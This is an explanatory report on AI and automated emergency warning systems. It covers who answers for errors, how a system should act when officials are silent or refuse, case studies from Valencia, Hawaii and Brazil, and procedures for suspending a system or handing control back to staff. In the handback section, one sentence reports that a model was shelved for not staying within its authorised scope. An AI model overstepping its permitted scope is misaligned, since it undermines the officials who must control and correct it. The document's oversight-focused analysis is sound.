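| Vendor | Explain the model's limits, show when an input has failed, and provide a way to reject its output and stop it | Article 14 |
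| Head of the flood service | Appoint trained officers, give them enough time and authority, keep the logs, and suspend the model if it becomes dangerous | Article 26 |
| Duty officer | Compare each recommendation with the gauges, reject it, and stop the model | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Mayor | Order or refuse an evacuation, whatever the model recommends | National law |
| Town council | See the test results and approve the threshold for recommending an evacuation | Good practice, in line with Green's proposal |

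The requirements in the duty officer's row are the hardest to meet. "Authority" should mean that the officer can reject the model's recommendation at two in the morning without asking a director or fearing for their job. The officer also needs a direct line to the mayor, because rejecting a recommendation to stay put may mean evacuating the town.

Now suppose the officer passes on a recommendation to evacuate Mill Lane, the mayor orders it, and the river never leaves its banks. Who should answer for the error depends on what caused it:

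- If the upper gauge had failed and the screen did not show it, the vendor is mainly responsible.
- If the screen did show it, but the officer had forty recommendations to check in an hour, the head of the service is responsible for the workload.
- If the officer had ten quiet minutes, saw the fault and passed the recommendation on anyway, the officer bears a large share of the blame.
- If everything worked and the council had set the threshold at a 5% chance of flooding, perhaps nobody made a mistake. About 19 of every 20 evacuations ordered at exactly that level would turn out to be unnecessary, and the council has to defend that choice to residents.

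A court might divide legal liability differently, depending on national law. But the service can tell these cases apart afterwards only if it recorded what the officer saw, how long they had to decide, and how many other recommendations were waiting. This record protects a careful officer from unfair blame. It also gives the head of the service a reason to fix the workload before the next flood, because the record would show whose decision it was.

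## What a system should do when the responsible authority is silent, divided or wrong

The division of duties at Millbrook works only if the mayor answers the phone. A flood service also has to plan for an authority that fails, which can happen in at least four ways. An official may see the forecast and refuse to issue a warning. The official may not answer because they are asleep, in a long meeting or cut off by a jammed phone line. Two authorities may disagree, as when a mayor wants people to go upstairs and a fire chief wants them out of the valley. An intruder may take over the authority's channel, as in the Brazilian breach.

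A refusal and a silence both leave residents without a warning, but they give a system very different evidence about the danger. Suppose a model forecasts a 50% chance of a flash flood on each of 100 evenings, and 50 floods follow. A reviewer as good as the one in the earlier delay calculation stops 40 of the 50 false alarms and one of the 50 true warnings, so the chance of a flood after a refusal is 1 in 41, or about 2%. Now suppose the office fails to reply on 15 of the flood evenings, when emergency calls overwhelm it, and on 3 of the 50 evenings without a flood. The chance of a flood after a silence is then 15 in 18, or about 83%. With the earlier illustrative losses (10 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed chance to warn), a warning is worth sending when the chance of a flood is above about 9%, so the system should accept a refusal but send the warning after a silence.

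These figures are invented, and the result for refusals holds only if the official has seen good evidence. A refusal given at 4 p.m. is a poor guide to what to do if the river doubles at 5 p.m., so the system should store the readings behind each refusal and ask again when they change. When two authorities disagree, it can send whatever both accept and pass the rest to the one legally responsible. If an intruder may control a channel, the system should not trust approvals or refusals from it until someone has called the authority back on a known number.

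### Valencia on 29 October 2024

Floods killed 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024. The cause was a *dana*, a low-pressure system cut off high in the atmosphere, which drew in moist air from the Mediterranean. People made that day's decisions without AI, but the records are detailed enough to show where a forecasting system might have helped.

Forecasters had expected heavy rain. The national weather service, AEMET, issued a first notice on 25 October, according to its own report, *Informe sobre el episodio meteorológico de precipitaciones torrenciales y persistentes* (2024). On the morning of the 29th, AEMET thought local totals could exceed 150 to 180 mm. The gauge at Turís recorded 772 mm, including 185 mm in one hour. The forecast was right about the day and the region but far too low for the worst-hit places.

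Under the region's flood plan, a director decides how to protect people and what to tell them. Emilio Argüeso, a senior emergencies official, was director until the emergency reached level 2 in the early afternoon, when the role passed to Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for justice and the interior. This account comes from the testimony of Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, in a transcript from Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament. The table also uses a log from the environment ministry, MITECO (2024), and court testimony in Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert states that it had been*. The ministry oversees the weather service and the river authority, and Suárez works for the region, so each had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

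| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 07:36 | Red rain warning for the province's southern coast | AEMET |
| 09:41 | Red warning for the northern coast and northern interior | AEMET |
| 12:07 | River authority reports 264 cubic metres per second, and rising, in the Poyo ravine | MITECO |
| 16:13 | It reports 28.7 in the Poyo, and falling | MITECO |
| 16:26–17:02 | Rainfall passes four alert thresholds at Chiva and in the Poyo ravine | MITECO |
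| About 17:10 | Emergency meeting begins | Congreso de los Diputados |
| About 17:15 | Suárez suggests a mass phone message for people trapped around Utiel, inland | Congreso de los Diputados |
| 18:05 | River authority declares that the Forata dam, on the Magro river, is in danger of failing | MITECO |
| 18:14–18:19 | Staff write an agreed alert text | Congreso de los Diputados |
| 18:43 | River authority reports 1,686 in the Poyo, and rising | MITECO |
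| 18:57 | A technician hears that the alert will go out | Ara |
| 19:08 | Officials postpone it | Ara |
| 20:11 | The alert reaches phones | Ara |

A forecasting system could have helped most between 16:26 and 18:43. The last reported flow in the Poyo, a ravine that runs through the towns south of the city, was low and dropping, but heavy rain was falling upstream and the river authority sent no new reading for two and a half hours. A model that converts rain into river flow might have predicted the surge. Even simple software could have marked the old reading as out of date once the rain passed its threshold, and fetched a new one.

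The data were freely available online. But Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert* reports a technician's testimony that staff had no orders to open the monitoring system and that nobody was assigned to watch the ravines. Firefighters had gone to the Poyo at midday and left in the early afternoon, but Suárez learned this only days later. The absence of new flow emails may have looked like good news, a form of automation bias that can occur without AI.

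The 18:43 figure was almost 60 times the previous one. The technician who received it made a log entry but told no superior. He testified that he did not know how much water the ravine could carry, and that there was no protocol for interrupting the meeting, which was in the next room. A forecasting system should have used the figure to name the towns about to flood. It also needed a way to interrupt the meeting, such as an alarm in the room that someone had to acknowledge.

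The discussion in the meeting had centred on the dam. Senior officials did not learn about the Poyo until after 19:00, when pictures and calls from mayors began to arrive, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*. They then delayed the alert because it had to cover the whole province, not only the towns below the dam. A system could have proposed sending the alert first to the towns already known to be in danger and widening the area a few minutes later.

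Other delays came from arguments that no forecast could settle. Suárez first drafted a message telling people to go to higher ground immediately. A fire service official feared a stampede, and the officials agreed on a message telling people to stay at home. They also discussed whether to tell the mayors first, and called a video conference that no mayor could join. Pradas doubted that she had the legal power to restrict people's movements, although Suárez thought she did. From 19:54, the chief of staff of Carlos Mazón, the regional president, sent her messages opposing confinement of the province, according to extracts that a deputy read out in the Congreso de los Diputados.

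The alert advised people to avoid travel. According to La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025), the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz, called it markedly late, and wrong in content because many victims died at home, in garages or in the street. Sending the "stay at home" text an hour and a half earlier would have fixed the timing but not the content, since people on a ground floor needed to be told to go upstairs.

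### What the courts have found so far

The judge is investigating Pradas and Argüeso, and her conclusions are not verdicts. In September 2026 she extended the investigation by six months (El Plural, *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción*, 2026). In October she found clear signs that the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, were avoidable (Europa Press, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes*, 2026). The investigation was still open later that month, at the second anniversary of the flood (Marco, *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, 2026). Suárez was asked in parliament whether an alert at about 18:30 would have saved lives, and he said he could not know.

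People were calling the emergency number for help by 17:10, and the judge concludes from these calls that the regional government knew the situation was serious from then on, Ara reports. This is compatible with the evidence that senior officials learned about the Poyo only after 19:00, because an institution can receive a report without anyone who has the power to act reading it. The emergency number took 19,000 calls that day, and a fault disabled 30 of its 120 lines. Suárez said that staff had no time to sort the calls and pass a summary to the meeting.

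Pradas's role has become clearer since video from the meeting showed her giving instructions on the content of the alert. According to Ballester (2026), in *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón*, the judge believes this disproves the claim that the message was purely a matter for technicians.

The judge also wanted to investigate Mazón, who had been at a long lunch that afternoon. The region's high court refused in March 2026. Its five judges held unanimously that emergency law gave him, as president, no specific duty to manage the flood, according to El Periódico's *El TSJCV archiva la causa de la dana para Mazón* (2026). He would have taken command only if he had declared a catastrophic emergency, or level 3, which he never did. The court considered that declaration discretionary. In April the investigating judge accepted that coordination had been the job of the plan's directors,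 according to El Español's *La jueza acata la decisión del TSJCV* (2026). The law therefore did not make the region's most senior politician the next person to call.

### Waiting, escalating, publishing or acting under a rule

Waiting for authorization is the right response to an informed refusal, or to a hazard slow enough that the system can ask again, but it is a bad response to silence in a flash flood, where delay is dangerous. A system that only waits can never order a needless evacuation or contradict officials. Waiting also allows for facts the system doesn't have, such as a blocked escape route. The technical staff in Valencia followed this policy. Suárez said they had instructions not to send the message without the director's authorization, and he doubted that any technician in Spain would have acted differently. Nobody had refused to warn the public, but the approval step had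 no deadline, and 74 minutes passed between the apparent decision to send the alert and its arrival.

Escalation keeps the decision with a person, and often the only problem is that the first official is busy. But each step takes minutes, and the next person may be just as hard to reach. Pradas could not contact Mazón for more than an hour that afternoon, according to Ara's *The DANA judge*. The environment minister's staff began trying to reach him at 19:48 and got through at 20:20, after the alert had gone out. The weather service called the region's civil protection office on two numbers shortly after 18:00, and nobody answered.

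The next person may also lack the power to act. Ara reports that the Spanish government asked the region to send the alert a few minutes after 18:00. However, Infobae's *El TSJCV registra la exposición razonada de la jueza de la dana* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, the region alone was responsible for managing the emergency from level 2 onwards. The central government could take command at level 3 if the region requested it, so this route depended on the same authority that had failed to decide. A deputy is useful only if the law already allows them to decide. The Valencian plan gave Argüeso that power at the lower levels, and it could be extended to cases where the minister has not answered within ten minutes.

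Publishing the forecast without instructions does not change who has the power to order an evacuation. It helps people who can look after themselves, and no single official can delay it. But Valencia already had a lot of public information, including red warnings from early morning and live river data, and it was not enough. Suárez said he had worried at midday that people around the city would feel safe because the sun was shining there. They cannot learn from a warning about rain over a large area that a flood is coming from hills 30 kilometres away. A useful forecast would include the streets at risk and the likely time. Even then, someone who knows that water is coming but not what to do may go down to the garage to save the car.

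By agreeing on a rule before an emergency, a council can settle the wording, the languages, the role of mayors and the legal powers in advance. The remaining steps can then be quick. Validating an alert took 2 minutes and 35 seconds, and the judge in the DANA case believes an effective message could have gone out at 17:20, according to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*.

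The main danger is that a system permitted to bypass officials will do so on a false alarm. The Poyo readings show how easily this could happen. By 12:07 the flow had already passed all three of the river authority's notice levels, so a rule tied to the third level would have alerted the towns six and a half hours before the evening surge. But by 16:13 the flow had fallen by almost 90%, and the alert would have looked like a mistake. Some people would have gone back downstairs, and officials might have switched the rule off just before they needed it.

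If the rule had required a new reading above the third level, it would have been triggered again at 18:43, 88 minutes before the real alert but after the ravine had begun to overflow. Adding heavy rain at Chiva as a trigger might have brought the warning forward to about 17:00, but with more false alarms. To know how many, the authority would have to check how often Chiva gets 30 mm of rain in an hour without a flood.

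A council can limit the danger by requiring two independent measurements, a fixed warning text and a small warning area. It should also let the system act when the responsible authority is silent, but never when the authority has refused and the refusal still fits the evidence. In the calculation at the start of this section, a system that overrode every refusal would have been wrong 40 times out of 41.

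### Triggers in humanitarian aid

Aid agencies already use rules agreed in advance to release money, an approach they call anticipatory action. Before the flood season, donors, governments and agencies agree on a forecast threshold (the trigger), what each agency will do when the forecast reaches it, and who will pay, so that nobody has to approve a budget while the river is rising.

In July 2020, UN agencies used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. They began to prepare when a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. They acted when the national forecasting centre predicted, about five days ahead, that the river would rise 85 centimetres above its danger level. Both forecasts came from conventional models. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate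 Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. The researchers did not assign the money at random, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

A warning service can copy the two stages but not the threshold, because a needless evacuation does more harm than a needless payment. It could open a shelter at the first stage and send the warning only at the second.

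### A timetable for a flash flood

Planners can build an escalation timetable by working backwards from the flood. The latest useful time to send a warning is the water's expected arrival time, minus the time people need to act, minus the time the message takes to reach them. Suppose that at 18:00 the model predicts water in Mill Lane at 19:30. Residents need 40 minutes to reach the school on Hill Road, and the message takes up to 5 minutes to reach every phone, so the warning must go out by 18:45.

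The illustrative timetable below uses the Millbrook council's earlier rule, which lets the system send a fixed text to three streets once the chance of a flash flood passes 20%. The council has since added that an official's refusal blocks the text.

| Time | Situation | What the system does | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 12% chance of a flood | Sends the duty officer the forecast, the readings and a draft, and asks for a reply by 18:08; asks staff to open the school | Duty officer |
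| 18:08 | No reply | Phones the named deputy; notifies the care home and the bus drivers | Deputy, with the same legal powers |
| 18:16 | No reply; 18% chance | Phones the regional duty director; publishes a street-level forecast without instructions | Regional director, under a power delegated in the flood plan |
| 18:25 | No reply; 30% chance, and a second gauge agrees | Sends the fixed text to the three streets | The council, through the rule it approved |
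| 18:25–18:45 | Flood may spread beyond the three streets | Keeps calling all three officials about a wider evacuation | Any of the three |

The system can use the rule before it finishes the calls. If the chance had jumped to 30% at 18:05, the system would have sent the fixed text then.

If the duty officer replies at 18:05 that the culvert is clear and no warning is needed, the system records the reason and stops escalating. If the chance of flooding then doubles, the system shows the officer the new readings and allows four minutes for another answer. If the officer does not reply this time, the rule for silence applies again.

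If the deputy wants people to go to the school and the regional director wants them to go upstairs, the system can send "Leave the ground floor now", which both accept, while they settle where people should go. If an approval comes from an unfamiliar account, or covers streets outside Millbrook, the system should hold that warning and have someone ring the duty officer. Police cars with loudspeakers can warn the three streets in the meantime.

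Millbrook should test the phone numbers without notice, including at two in the morning. If the deputy misses three calls out of four, calling the deputy mostly adds eight minutes of delay, and the council should name someone else.

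## Cancelling an alert, suspending a system and returning control during an emergency

Someone may also need to reach those officials after a warning has gone out, so they can withdraw it or take over from the system that sent it. Cancelling an alert corrects a single message. Suspending a system switches it off but allows it to be turned back on later. Handback returns a task from a system to the people responsible for it while the work continues.

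If Millbrook's system sends an evacuation text to the wrong street, the duty officer can cancel it if they have the authority to do so and access to every channel that carried it. The vendor can switch off the model but has no right to tell residents that they are safe. Once the model is off, somebody on duty has to know how to make the next forecast.

| Act | What changes | What the person needs |
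|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an alert | People learn that one message no longer applies | Authority to issue warnings, and access to the channels that carried the message |
| Suspending a system | The source stops sending for a time | Control of the software, its credentials or its network connection |
| Handing back a task | People do the work the system was doing | Knowledge of the current situation, practice, and enough staff |

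### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (HI-EMA) mistakenly warned the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way, adding "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". AI played no part in the error. The agency said on social media after 13 minutes that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to correct the alert on phones and broadcasts, according to the *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

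Hawaii's false missile alert began with a drill at a change of shift. McGinnis (2018) describes what happened in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her written evidence to the US Senate on behalf of the FCC. The night supervisor mentioned the drill to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor assumed that the night shift would run it and was not in the room. The recording that started the drill included both the word "exercise" and the text of a real alert, and the employee responsible for issuing the alert thought the attack was real. Nobody else thought so, and McGinnis therefore concludes that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert.

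According to the FCC, staff realized the error very quickly, so discovering it took little of the 38 minutes. But their checklist had no step for telling the public that an alert was false. McGinnis treats cancellation and correction as separate tasks that each need a procedure. A cancellation can remove a message from the network, as CAP allows, without explaining anything to people already sheltering. HI-EMA announced a review of its cancellation procedures only after the false alert, in its *Hawaii Emergency Management Agency statement on missile launch false alarm* (2018).

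The four national carriers passed the alert on within seconds and had no discretion to question or stop it. This rule is sensible for real emergencies, but it means any correction must come from the sender.

According to HI-EMA's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), the agency introduced a two-person rule for missile tests and real missile alerts, and the governor suspended drills until the agency had analysed the event. Without drills, staff can't practise correcting a false alert. McGinnis recommends regular tests in a closed environment, which would let staff keep practising, and wants agencies to send corrections over the same systems that carried the false alert. If HI-EMA had written and approved a correction in advance, an officer could probably have sent it within a minute or two.

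Cancelling a real alert by mistake would be dangerous, because people would leave shelter. Cancelling also avoids less loss once people have acted on the alert. With the earlier illustrative losses (*C* = 10 for a false alarm and *L* = 100 for a missed chance to warn), an alert is worth sending when the chance of the hazard is above *C*/(*C* + *L*), or about 9%. If half the loss from a false alarm has already occurred by the time doubts arise, cancelling avoids only the remaining 5, so the alert is worth keeping until the chance drops below 5/105, or about 5%.

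An agency should therefore leave an existing alert in force when the chance of the hazard is between 5% and 9%, even though it would not issue a new one. It can send an update saying that it is checking the alert and that people should stay where they are. The gap also prevents a fluctuating forecast from switching an alert on and off. In Hawaii, the chance of a missile was practically zero as soon as staff understood the mistake, so they had no reason to wait before cancelling the alert.

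### The earthquake alert in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro

At about 2:20 a.m. on 14 February 2025, Google's earthquake system warned Android users in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro of an earthquake of up to magnitude 5.5 in the sea near Ubatuba. Millions of phones received the alert, according to Brasil de Fato (2025). According to A Gazeta, São Paulo's civil defence agency said at about 3 a.m. that it had issued no earthquake alert and that the University of São Paulo's seismology centre had recorded no earthquake in the state.

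The agency took about as long to issue its denial as Hawaii took to correct its alert, but unlike Hawaii, it had not sent the alert. It could tell people who looked for information that no earthquake had occurred, but only Google could withdraw the message from their phones or switch off the system.

Google apologized and announced that it had "promptly disabled" the system in Brazil, according to the English version of its statement in 9to5Google. It said the system had detected signals from phones near the coast, but did not explain what caused them. Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure* reports that the company blamed offshore activity, which the statement does not mention. Aderson Nascimento, vice-president of the Brazilian Geophysical Society, told Brasil de Fato that many phones might have vibrated together by coincidence. He also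 complained that nobody outside Google had access to the data or the algorithm.

Nascimento wants a person to review such alerts, but in a real earthquake the review would use up most of the warning time. Sergio Fontes, who coordinates Brazil's seismographic network, suspected that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). Better calibration is the more practical remedy because large earthquakes are rare there. Suppose the software produces one false match a year in every region. About 95% of alerts would be right in a region that has 20 earthquakes a year large enough for an alert, but only about 5% would be right in a region that has one every 20 years. The 5% is below the 9% at which an automatic earthquake alert is worth sending. Google could require more phones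 to report before it sends an alert where large earthquakes are rare.

The service has since returned, but it is unclear when, or what convinced Google that it was safe. By March 2026, Google's *Get help during an emergency with your Android phone* listed Brazil among the countries where the system was active. Gazeta's 2026 article on the false alert, *Celulares Android podem ajudar a prever terremoto?*, repeats Google's original statement and gives neither a cause nor a return date. Brazil's telecoms regulator opened an administrative proceeding on the day of the alert. In October 2026, Google extended the system from 98 to more than 200 countries and regions, according to Pplware's *Android vai avisar antes de a terra tremer*. Governments of the newly added countries could ask how they would learn that Google had switched the alerts off, and what it would check before switching them on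 again.

### When to suspend a system and when to let it return

Suspending earthquake alerts probably did little harm in Brazil, which has few large earthquakes, but it could have led to more deaths in Venezuela. Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck there on 24 June 2026, and Google sent alerts to 11.4 million people, some of whom had up to two minutes to react. Venezuela has no national earthquake warning system, so a suspension that month would have left these people with no early warning.

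São Paulo state's civil defence agency could not send phone alerts during heavy rain that same week, because officials had suspended the states' access to Brazil's civil defence platform after the breach of 20 June. On 23 and 24 June, 76 mm of rain fell in São Paulo city within 24 hours, and 105 mm in the town of Cerquilho. The agency relied mainly on social media instead, according to *Em meio a fortes chuvas, Defesa Civil de SP diz que alerta* (2026).

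States were supposed to be able to send alerts through the national centre, according to Correio Braziliense's *Após ataque, Defesa Civil restringe sistema de alerta aos estados* (2026), but São Paulo's agency still described phone alerts as suspended. A replacement route helps little if the people who need it don't know about it, don't trust it or have never practised using it.

GZH's *Alerta falso da Defesa Civil afeta o RS* (2026) reports that Rio Grande do Sul's civil defence coordinator pointed to official social media accounts with more than 700,000 followers, the press, and regional and municipal offices. The state has about 11 million residents, so even if every follower lived there and read every post, the accounts would directly reach only about 6% of residents. The accounts also can't wake people at night, as a phone alarm can.

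Despite these costs, the suspension was justified at first. When officials do not know who is sending alerts, they cannot trust any of them and should cut off access immediately. They should then narrow the suspension as they learn more. The government found no evidence of "structural damage" to the platform's core, according to The Record. It could therefore block outside accounts and let the national centre keep working. After the false alarm in Nevada, ShakeAlert's operators also limited their suspension, disconnecting some stations and keeping the rest of the network running.

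When a system is merely inaccurate, the office should compare it with whatever would replace it. In this invented example, 10 streets will flood tonight and 30 will not. The losses are again 100 for each flooded street that gets no warning and 10 for each false alarm.

| Source of warnings | Flooded streets warned | False alarms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing model | 6 | 3 | 570 |
| Simple rule based on river gauges | 8 | 10 | 700 |
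| Social media posts that reach a third of residents in the flooded streets | Equivalent to 3.3 | 0 | 330 |

The office should suspend the model if it can fall back on the gauge rule, even though the rule produces more false alarms. If its only fallback is social media, it should keep the failing model running and have someone check its output. An office therefore needs to know how well its fallback works before deciding when to suspend the main system.

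A system should return only when:

- someone has found the cause of the failure, and has fixed it or removed the faulty part;
- the system handles a replay of the failure correctly, along with replays of past severe events;
- it has run alongside staff for a while without permission to send anything;
- a named official has approved the return and published the reasons.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Google met the first condition in Brazil. More is publicly known about the return of the civil defence platform. *Defesa Civil aumenta segurança contra hackers e quer novo sistema* (Gabriel, 2026) reports that the ministry ran further tests and planned to launch a more secure version in July. The ministry gave no date for restoring the states' full access, which was fair while the investigation continued but made it harder for them to plan.

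The trial run also has to be long enough to reveal rare but serious errors. If a tool makes a serious error in 1% of its drafts, the chance that 300 drafts contain none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An office would therefore need about 300 drafts without a serious error before it could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%. A small flood service might take years to write that many, so most of the test cases would have to come from past floods or other rivers.

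### Why people struggle to take over suddenly

If the fallback is a person, switching off the system may leave them with a job they can't do straight away. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which is usually the hardest part. The operator then gets little practice and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who is suddenly handed control doesn't have time to do this.

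Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over decisions when automation fails in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with varying amounts of help from a program, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the program were slower to decide after it failed than people who had worked without it. They had noticed the basic facts about as well but understood less of what those facts meant. People who kept some part in the decisions lost less of that understanding. A duty officer who had left decisions to a program might likewise know the river level but not which street would flood next.

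Later research suggests that people lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. Their control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. This suggests that a flood office should focus its practice on interpreting the situation rather than operating the software.

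The time people need to resume control also varies widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds when there was no emergency. A procedure that allowed only the average time would give the slower half of its users too little time.

Experts who use AI may also lose skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients examined before and after may explain some of the fall.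 None of these studies involved flood forecasters, who have much longer than a driver to take over but also have to monitor many places at once.

Workload also rises when control returns to an officer. If a district needs 12 updated warnings an hour, checking AI drafts at two minutes each takes the officer 24 minutes. Writing the same warnings by hand at ten minutes each takes two hours, so an officer working alone would fall six warnings further behind every hour, even with perfect knowledge of the river and no loss of skill.

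### A handback in six steps

A handback procedure should give the person time to understand the situation and make sure that someone is always responsible for the task. The following steps would suit a flood office:

1. The system or a member of staff signals that a handback is starting, with a short reason and an alarm that someone has to acknowledge.
2. A one-screen summary gives the latest readings, the alerts in force and when they expire, the messages waiting to go out, and the next decision with its deadline.
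3. A named person repeats the open actions aloud or in writing and accepts the task.
4. The person and the system work side by side for an agreed time. The system continues to forecast, but the person decides what to send.
5. An administrator removes the system's permission to send, change or cancel alerts.
6. If nobody accepts the task by a fixed deadline, a simpler rule or another office takes it over.

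The handover summary should come from the message log and the instruments, because a failing model may also misreport the situation. Asking the officer to repeat the open actions is a better test of whether they understand the situation than asking them to press "accept", which they can do without reading anything.

The overlap is suitable only when the system is honest but inaccurate. If an intruder may control it, an administrator should remove its permissions first, even though this leaves the officer with less help. In either case, the administrator should cancel the system's credentials on the alert network instead of telling it to stop. This matters even more for general-purpose agents. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

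### A model that fails midway through a flood

One evening at Millbrook, branches block the bridge while the river is high. The flood model does not account for debris, so it forecasts a falling river while the water behind the bridge rises. Mill Lane already has a warning, but Station Road does not. Water will reach Station Road at 21:20. Delivery and evacuation take 45 minutes, as before, so the warning must go out by 20:35.

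| Time | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | For the third reading in a row, the river is well above the forecast; software sounds an alarm and blocks any cancellation the model has drafted | Signal |
| 20:02 | The screen shows that the Mill Lane alert expires at 21:00, that the model wants to cancel it, and that Station Road has no warning | Summary |
| 20:05 | The duty officer repeats these points, accepts the task and calls in a colleague | Confirmation |
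| 20:05–20:20 | The officer compares the gauge with the bridge camera and extends the Mill Lane alert, while the model continues to run | Overlap |
| 20:20 | An administrator removes the model's permission to send, change or cancel alerts | Removal of permissions |
| 20:30 | The officer finishes writing the Station Road warning and sends it | |

The warning goes out with five minutes to spare. Without the block at 20:00, an officer who trusted the model might have approved its draft and told people on Mill Lane that the danger had passed. When a model starts to fail during a flood, the office should first withdraw the model's power to cancel alerts, because a needless alert that stays in force for another 20 minutes usually does less harm than a mistaken all-clear.

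If the alarm had sounded at 20:15, the same procedure would have produced the warning at 20:45, ten minutes too late. In that case, the officer should send a short warning prepared in advance and finish the handback afterwards. A prepared warning would also have helped in the original timetable, where the officer spent ten minutes writing one that Millbrook could have drafted months before.

The alarm also depends on a working gauge. If the gauge had stuck at a low level, its reading would have agreed with the model's forecast and the software would have detected nothing. Anyone on duty should therefore be able to start a handback, for example after seeing the bridge on camera or taking a call from a resident. A faulty gauge could also make a sound model look wrong, so the officer should be able to refuse the handback and record why. The software should repeat the alarm if the difference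 between forecast and reading grows.

Writing the district's 12 updates an hour would still take two people working full-time. If the colleague cannot come, the officer should update only the alerts for streets where the danger has changed and extend the others unchanged.

At 22:00 the branches break loose, and the model's forecasts begin to match the gauge again. The officer should still leave the model suspended for the night, because more debris could block the bridge at any time and nobody has yet tested the model under these conditions.

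## Withdrawing or transferring a system when its role ends

Retirement permanently ends a system's operational use, whereas an office that suspends a system expects to use it again. A transfer passes a working system, and responsibility for it, to another institution. A system's role may end because the emergency is over, its contract or funding stops, a better system replaces it, or it proves unfit. Offices may discover suddenly that a model is unfit, but they usually know a contract's end date years ahead. Even so, two American warning services stopped operating in 2025 because of contract and funding problems, although neither had a technical failure.

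### When the emergency is over

During a flood, Millbrook might give its warning system access that nobody would normally allow. Phone companies might report how many phones are still in each street, and the health service might share a list of residents who use oxygen at home. The council might let the system text the whole town instead of three streets. Residents may accept this while lives are at risk. That reason no longer applies once the water has gone down, but the data feeds and credentials keep working until someone switches them off.

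People tend to find other uses for data collected in an emergency. Singapore's government first told residents that data from TraceTogether, a Covid-19 contact-tracing programme that used Bluetooth and no AI, would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and parliament then limited this to serious offences. People who expect their data to be reused may refuse to register for help in the next emergency, even if the second use has a respectable aim such as investigating serious crime. Intruders can also get in through forgotten accounts, as may have happened in the Brazilian breach.

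Delegated powers should also lapse. If the permission to text the whole town were still active in July, it would cover a thunderstorm the councillors had never discussed.

The safest arrangement is to give each special permission an expiry time, as CAP allows for alerts. For example, access might end at noon on Friday unless the mayor renews it. If there is a second flood that week, the mayor can extend access with one signature. Without an expiry time, someone has to remember to revoke access during the clean-up. The software should send a renewal reminder a day ahead so that access does not run out while an alert is in force.

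Some permissions should end before others. The system's permission to text the whole town can end with the last alert, but the ambulance service may need the list of residents who use oxygen until everyone is back home. Millbrook must keep the record of forecasts, approvals and messages much longer, because a court may want it years later, as in Valencia, but it should delete data on people's movements and medical details. If an investigator may need some of that personal data, another body can hold a sealed copy with its own deletion date.

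### When a contract lapses: the US weather translations

Lilt, an AI translation company, began translating the US National Weather Service's products in late 2023. It replaced manual translation, which the agency had called labour-intensive and unsustainable (O'Malley, 2025, *National Weather Service no longer translating products*). The contract was worth $5.8 million over five years and came up for renewal every spring (*US Weather Service Set to Halt Foreign-Language Forecasts*, 2025).

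The contract lapsed on 1 April 2025 and the translations stopped, according to Borunda (2025). The Baltimore Banner lists the languages as Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, while Grist's *The National Weather Service reinstated translation alerts* lists Tagalog instead of French. The agency's parent body, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), announced on 24 April that it had reinstated the contract and expected the service back by 28 April, according to Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025). Members of Congress confirmed a month later that the translations had returned, and complained of a "dangerous gap", which had lasted almost four weeks (Office of Rep. Barragán, *Letter to NWS re Language Access in Weather Alerts and Forecasts*, 2025).

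The agency said the contract had lapsed, whereas Grist reports that the agency decided not to renew it. Other NOAA contracts were in doubt that week. One with Amazon Web Services, due to end on 4 April, received a last-minute extension, according to PBS News' *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*.

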